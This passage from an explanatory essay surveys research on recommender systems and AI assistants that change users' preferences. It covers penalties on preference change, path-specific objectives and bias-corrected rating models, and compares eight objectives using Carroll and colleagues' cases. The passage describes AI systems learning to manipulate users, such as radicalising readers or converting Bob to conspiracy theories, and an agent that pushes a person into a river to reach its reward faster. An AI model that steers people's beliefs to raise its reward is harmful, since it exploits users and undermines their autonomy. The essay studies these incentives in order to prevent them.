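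The better policy recommended films that users would come to like more and that were unlike the harmful ones. It therefore shifted users' preferences by design, which Carroll and colleagues' objective would discourage. A designer who can identify harmful content may prefer this approach, while the penalty on change is meant for cases where nobody can say which preferences are better.

*Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) warns about penalties that a system applies only after signs of harm and that then fade. Once the penalty has faded, the same policy can set off the same spread of harmful content if the same situation recurs. Carroll and colleagues' terms are a permanent part of the objective, so they would not fade.

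Some proposals don't use a penalty. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) mixes in items that differ from a user's current opinion and plots engagement against polarisation for 100 simulated users. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users protect themselves by clicking less as their opinions drift. A user who keeps cutting back returns to her original opinion in the long run but also ends up getting nothing from the service. A user who sets a limit on the drift she will tolerate can keep some of the benefit. She has to notice the drift, though, which is hard when her standards are changing too.

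For language models, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) penalises slanted text instead of changes in the user, so it doesn't need to estimate anyone's preferences. Another model rates the political slant of each answer from 1 to 5. A balanced answer, rated 3, earns 4 points of reward, while the most slanted answers earn 1.

But the slant or style of a text may not predict its effect well. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured how far people's beliefs moved in 1,035 conversations with language models, some of which had hidden incentives. The presence of manipulative strategies did not correlate with the size of the change. Language models predicted the change moderately well, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, meaning that their predictions explained about 9 to 25 per cent of the variation. Some models consistently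 predicted too much change and others too little.

The result concerns beliefs after a conversation rather than tastes after months of recommendations, and a network trained on a company's logs might predict better than a general-purpose language model. Still, the result comes from real people, and the predictions were much less accurate than the near-perfect estimates in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. With a predictor this weak, a penalty would often apply to changes that had not occurred and miss some real ones.

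## Removing the incentive, and choosing whose preferences count

A penalty on preference change works only as well as designers can measure the change. Designers may instead be able to remove the system's incentive to change preferences, though they can't remove its ability to influence people, because anything a recommender shows may change someone.

### Reward that bypasses the user's preferences

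In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a variable delicate if it is hard to say what value it ought to have and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. Designers mark such variables, Z, and choose a default action, ā. They then train the system to choose the action a with the highest value of

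E[U after a, with Z as ā would have made it]

where U is the total reward. The action affects everything else as usual, but the calculation ignores whatever it does to Z.

In the earlier example of two articles, the political one gets fewer clicks today but strengthens the reader's opinions, which raises her chance of clicking tomorrow from 40 to 70 per cent. In the table, the neutral article is the default.

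| Article shown today | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Neutral | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the political article. Path-specific training favours the neutral one, because tomorrow's click now counts the same whichever article she reads today.

This differs from a penalty because the system has no reason to keep her opinions as they are. If they change for some other reason, it can adapt. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent takes the long way. But if one of its random moves knocks the person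 in, it then takes the short way. The researchers think this flexibility is often desirable. A recommender trained this way would likewise make use of any new taste it had accidentally given a user.

### What the designers have to know

To calculate a path-specific reward, designers need a causal graph of the user and the service. They have to decide which variables it contains and which of those are delicate, and find a way to observe them. They also have to estimate how the delicate variables would have developed after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this: simulating a policy the designers trust, assuming a rule for how the variables develop naturally, or holding them at their present values.

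Experiments can give the answer only for effects within a single step. A company can show a reader either article, but it can't have her read the political one while her opinions develop as if she had read the neutral one. The researchers say the quantity can be calculated in a simulation or approximated under further assumptions. In practice, a company would rely on a model of its users, as it does with a penalty.

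The choice of delicate variables can also backfire. In the earlier clickbait example, if the designers mark readers' trust as delicate, the system ignores any loss of trust and shows clickbait to every trusting reader. If they leave trust unmarked, a system with a long enough horizon has an incentive to protect it.

Farquhar and colleagues made a choice of this kind when they tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They treated users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty, since a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. The outer loop, which copies the best-performing recommenders, scored each one as if its users' tastes had developed without its influence. Tastes drifted less than with ordinary scoring, and the recommenders remained about as accurate. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended. Training time increased by less than 15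 per cent. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it by making the recommenders more accurate.

### Clicks predicted by a fixed user model

Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose a simpler design that rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user cannot raise this reward, because the model stays the same. The system still has an incentive to pick content the user would originally have liked. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a special case of their method, in which the delicate variable keeps its initial value.

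The model soon goes out of date. Suppose in January it correctly gives a reader a 20 per cent chance of clicking on articles about nightlife and a 5 per cent chance for articles about babies. By June she has a baby, and the true figures have swapped. The system keeps showing her nightlife articles because it is scored on predicted clicks, and the model still predicts 20 per cent when she clicks on only 5 per cent. The company can refit the model in June, but the new model will also reflect any changes the recommender has caused in readers since January. If the company then keeps whichever version of the recommender scores best after refitting, it may again select for versions that influence readers.

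How the company builds the model also matters. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that companies commonly fit such models to past clicks, so a change in how people react to recommendations would also change the predictions. Suppose the logs show that people who read political articles in one week click more in the next. A model that predicts two weeks of clicks from a reader's initial opinions and a list of articles can learn this pattern. A system that plans with the model then has an incentive to show political articles first, even though the model never changes. To remove the incentive, the model must predict each click as if the earlier articles had not changed the reader's opinions, which again requires causal knowledge.

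A fixed model also doesn't stop a system from exploiting a bias that users already have. If more people buy the premium plan when a page preselects it, an accurate model will predict those extra sales, and a system rewarded for predicted sales will preselect the plan.

### Correcting for biased choices

Designers can instead try to work out which choices reflect a bias and learn less from them. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) do this for the ratings used to train language models. Developers usually assume that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 with probability

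logistic(β(r₁ − r₂)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the true rewards for the two replies, and β is the person's assumed rationality. Using one fixed β for everybody treats mistakes as random noise, but a bias pushes many people the same way. One of the paper's examples is Tversky and Kahneman's question about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. If most raters prefer that answer, the reward model learns to score it higher.

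Horter and colleagues ask a second language model to estimate the probability, D, that a bias influenced the choice. They then give each rating its own β:

β = logistic(k(c − D))

The threshold c sets how much suspicion it takes to lower a rating's weight substantially, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. With k = 10 and c = 0.5, for example, a rating with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The judge assesses the rater's chosen answer rather than the question, so someone who gets the Linda question right keeps almost full weight. Unlike Williams and colleagues' filter, which removed suspect conversations altogether, this method keeps them with less weight.

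The researchers tested the method on published questions designed to trigger 29 biases. They trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on ratings from simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

| Training | Correct answers to new questions |
|---|---|
| None on these ratings | 42.4% |
| Fixed β of 1 | 1.8% |
| Adjusted β | 67.6% |

This is a large improvement, but the ratings did not come from real people, whose biases may be harder to spot than those in purpose-built questions.

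The benefit depends on how accurately the judge identifies the biased answer. For 21 of the biases, the judge was right more than 85 per cent of the time, and adjusting β improved the model's accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For four others, the judge was right less than 55 per cent of the time, and the model's accuracy improved by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues observe that even these nearly random judgements did not make the model worse. But with a fixed β the model was right only 1.8 per cent of the time overall, so its accuracy could hardly have fallen.

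A judge that is consistently wrong would probably do harm. Suppose there are three biased ratings for every sound one. With the settings above, if the judge gives biased choices a D of 0.9 and sound ones 0.1, the total weights favour the sound answer by about 18 to 1. If it swaps those scores, the weights favour the biased answer by about 160 to 1. The researchers guarded against this by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse systematic errors. They also added random noise to the judge's scores, which lowered its accuracy from 83 to 57 per cent. The average gain on pairs it judged correctly still exceeded the average damage on the others, but the ratio of gain to damage fell from 1.84 to 1.12. For this test they recalculated the weights but did not retrain the model.

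Labelled examples require a known right answer. Probability theory supplies one for the Linda problem, but nothing comparable exists for priority boarding. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, cite proofs that no method can in general learn people's biases from their behaviour alone. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. An observer can't tell which without assuming something about the player's aims or skill. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

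A company can stop an algorithm from exploiting users with pre-ticked boxes without estimating anyone's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes the actions an algorithm learns from the interaction structure that designers set. If the designers leave the box empty and let the algorithm choose only which product to offer, it cannot learn to tick the box. This won't work for a chatbot, because its wording is both the product and the presentation.

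### Influence without a motive

None of these methods stops a system from influencing people as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require stability, meaning that unintended influence must be unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people hear many points of view and can think critically about them.

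Users' tastes were not stable in Farquhar and colleagues' own simulation. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes, and accurate ones changed them faster. Removing the incentive slowed this drift but did not stop it. A single counterexample can show that a variable is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

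Removing the incentive may sometimes make no difference. Suppose the articles that interest a reader most also make her more extreme. A system that optimises only for her present interest will show her the same articles as one that optimises for radicalising her. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) makes the general point that an incentive to control one variable can lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another.

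### Eight ways to score a changing person

If a system will influence people anyway, its designers need a way to judge the result. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, most of which differ in which version of the person's preferences they use to score each step. They test the objectives on several small examples, including one where a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and another where an AI trainer can nudge Diana into being more active.

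Another example, the "writer's curse", comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate each step of it at −10.

The table shows the best policy under each objective, with a horizon of at least three steps for every objective except the myopic one. Where several policies tie, the table shows the least desirable, as Carroll and colleagues do.

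| Objective | Whose views score each step | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Convert | Leave alone | Nudge |
| Final | The person's at the end | Convert | Push to write | Nudge |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leave alone | Push to write | Leave alone |
| Natural-shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Leave alone | Push to write | Leave alone |
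| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Leave alone | Push to write | Leave alone |
| Privileged | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

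Real-time reward, the objective of a recommender that counts clicks, fails in Bob's case. It creates no incentive to influence Derek, because his dislike of life as a poet would lower the reward at every later step.

One argument for final reward is that people often judge better in hindsight. But it gives no weight to earlier objections, so it favours converting Bob even over a single step. With Derek, the best policy is to push him to write until the last step and then stop pushing. His old ambition returns, and he gives his time as a poet a high score. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual training of language models on human feedback, in which people rate a reply after it may already have persuaded them.

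Initial reward can harm people even though changes in them cannot affect the scoring. The ambitious Derek wants to be a poet, so the system makes him one and keeps him at it, however unhappy he becomes. Satisfying his original preferences requires changing them. This objective can also lock people in. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he recovered. A fixed user model carries the same risks.

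Natural-shifts reward scores the system by the preferences a person would have developed without it, which handles the case of the reader who has a baby. Carroll and colleagues place path-specific objectives in this group. But Derek's ambition would have lasted without the assistant, so the system still pushes him. The objective also leaves out helping people improve beyond what they would have managed alone.

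Constrained real-time reward forbids the system from changing how the person's views would naturally develop. This prevents influence by definition, but in most of the examples it leaves the system doing nothing. With myopic reward, the system doesn't convert Bob, but it produces clickbait and misses any benefit that takes planning.

Privileged reward uses a single set of preferences that the designers consider correct. These might be a person's preferences after correction for biases, as in Horter and colleagues' method, or what she would want if she knew more and thought faster, an ideal associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Somebody has to choose the set, and even a reasonable choice can go wrong, since designers who privilege Derek's ambition, for example, would still produce the same unhappy poet.

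### When every version of the person must agree

Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective, ParetoUD, to allow some influence without deciding whose views are right. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every cognitive state θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as scored in that state. In other words, no possible version of the person would rather the system had done nothing. Among these policies, ParetoUD picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other would be better for one version without being worse for another.

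It can permit real help. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor's possible future selves, the cook and the teacher, disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor all prefer either career to staying stuck. The system may therefore encourage either career.

Inaction always passes the test, because a policy only has to be at least as good as inaction. Often no other policy passes. Bob's original self rules out even a single exposure to conspiracy theories, and Diana's tired self rules out every nudge. Any version of the person can rule out a policy, so the more versions a system could bring about, the fewer policies can pass.

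Carroll and colleagues suggest that if doing nothing is the only policy that passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. This advice is sensible for a feed of conspiracy theories, but harder to accept for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose whole purpose may be to change people in ways they resist at first.

Philosophers have had a similar debate about nudges. Carroll and colleagues cite Paul and Sunstein's proposal that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, so he asks for the person's agreement both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends his requirement to every version of the person that could arise.

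### Living without a perfect objective

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Designers can either act only where the benefit is unambiguous, which often means doing nothing, or decide which influence is acceptable, which they will sometimes get wrong. Better data would not remove this choice, because the examples already assume complete knowledge of how each person's evaluations change.

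However, the examples are tiny and show only that each objective fails in some case. The designer of a service with one narrow purpose could choose the objective whose faults matter least for that purpose. This choice is much harder for the designer of a general assistant, which will serve both people like Bob and people like Diana.

Carroll and colleagues remain "cautiously optimistic" because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing preferences, and societies hold elections despite proofs that no voting rule has every desirable property. The comparison is encouraging, but a reinforcement learner, unlike a friend giving advice, may have practised on millions of people to find out what wins their approval. The researchers also warn that companies' economic interests will often conflict with users' well-being.

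In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran try to extend this approach. They think ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Since they regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, they want to govern it. Their system would pursue an estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change her. These include limits on the total influence, on conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values, and on how dissatisfied she would be when looking back at the end.

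Nudging Diana could satisfy both conditions. It may reduce the conflict between her wish to rest and her wish to be fit, and her energised self would approve. But converting Bob might satisfy them too, since his new wants and values could agree perfectly and he would be glad of the change. Other conditions would have to rule out his conversion, such as the cap on influence or the paper's requirement that changes be "epistemically grounded". A cap tight enough to protect Bob could also stop the trainer from helping Diana, so designers would still have to decide how much change to allow and what kind.
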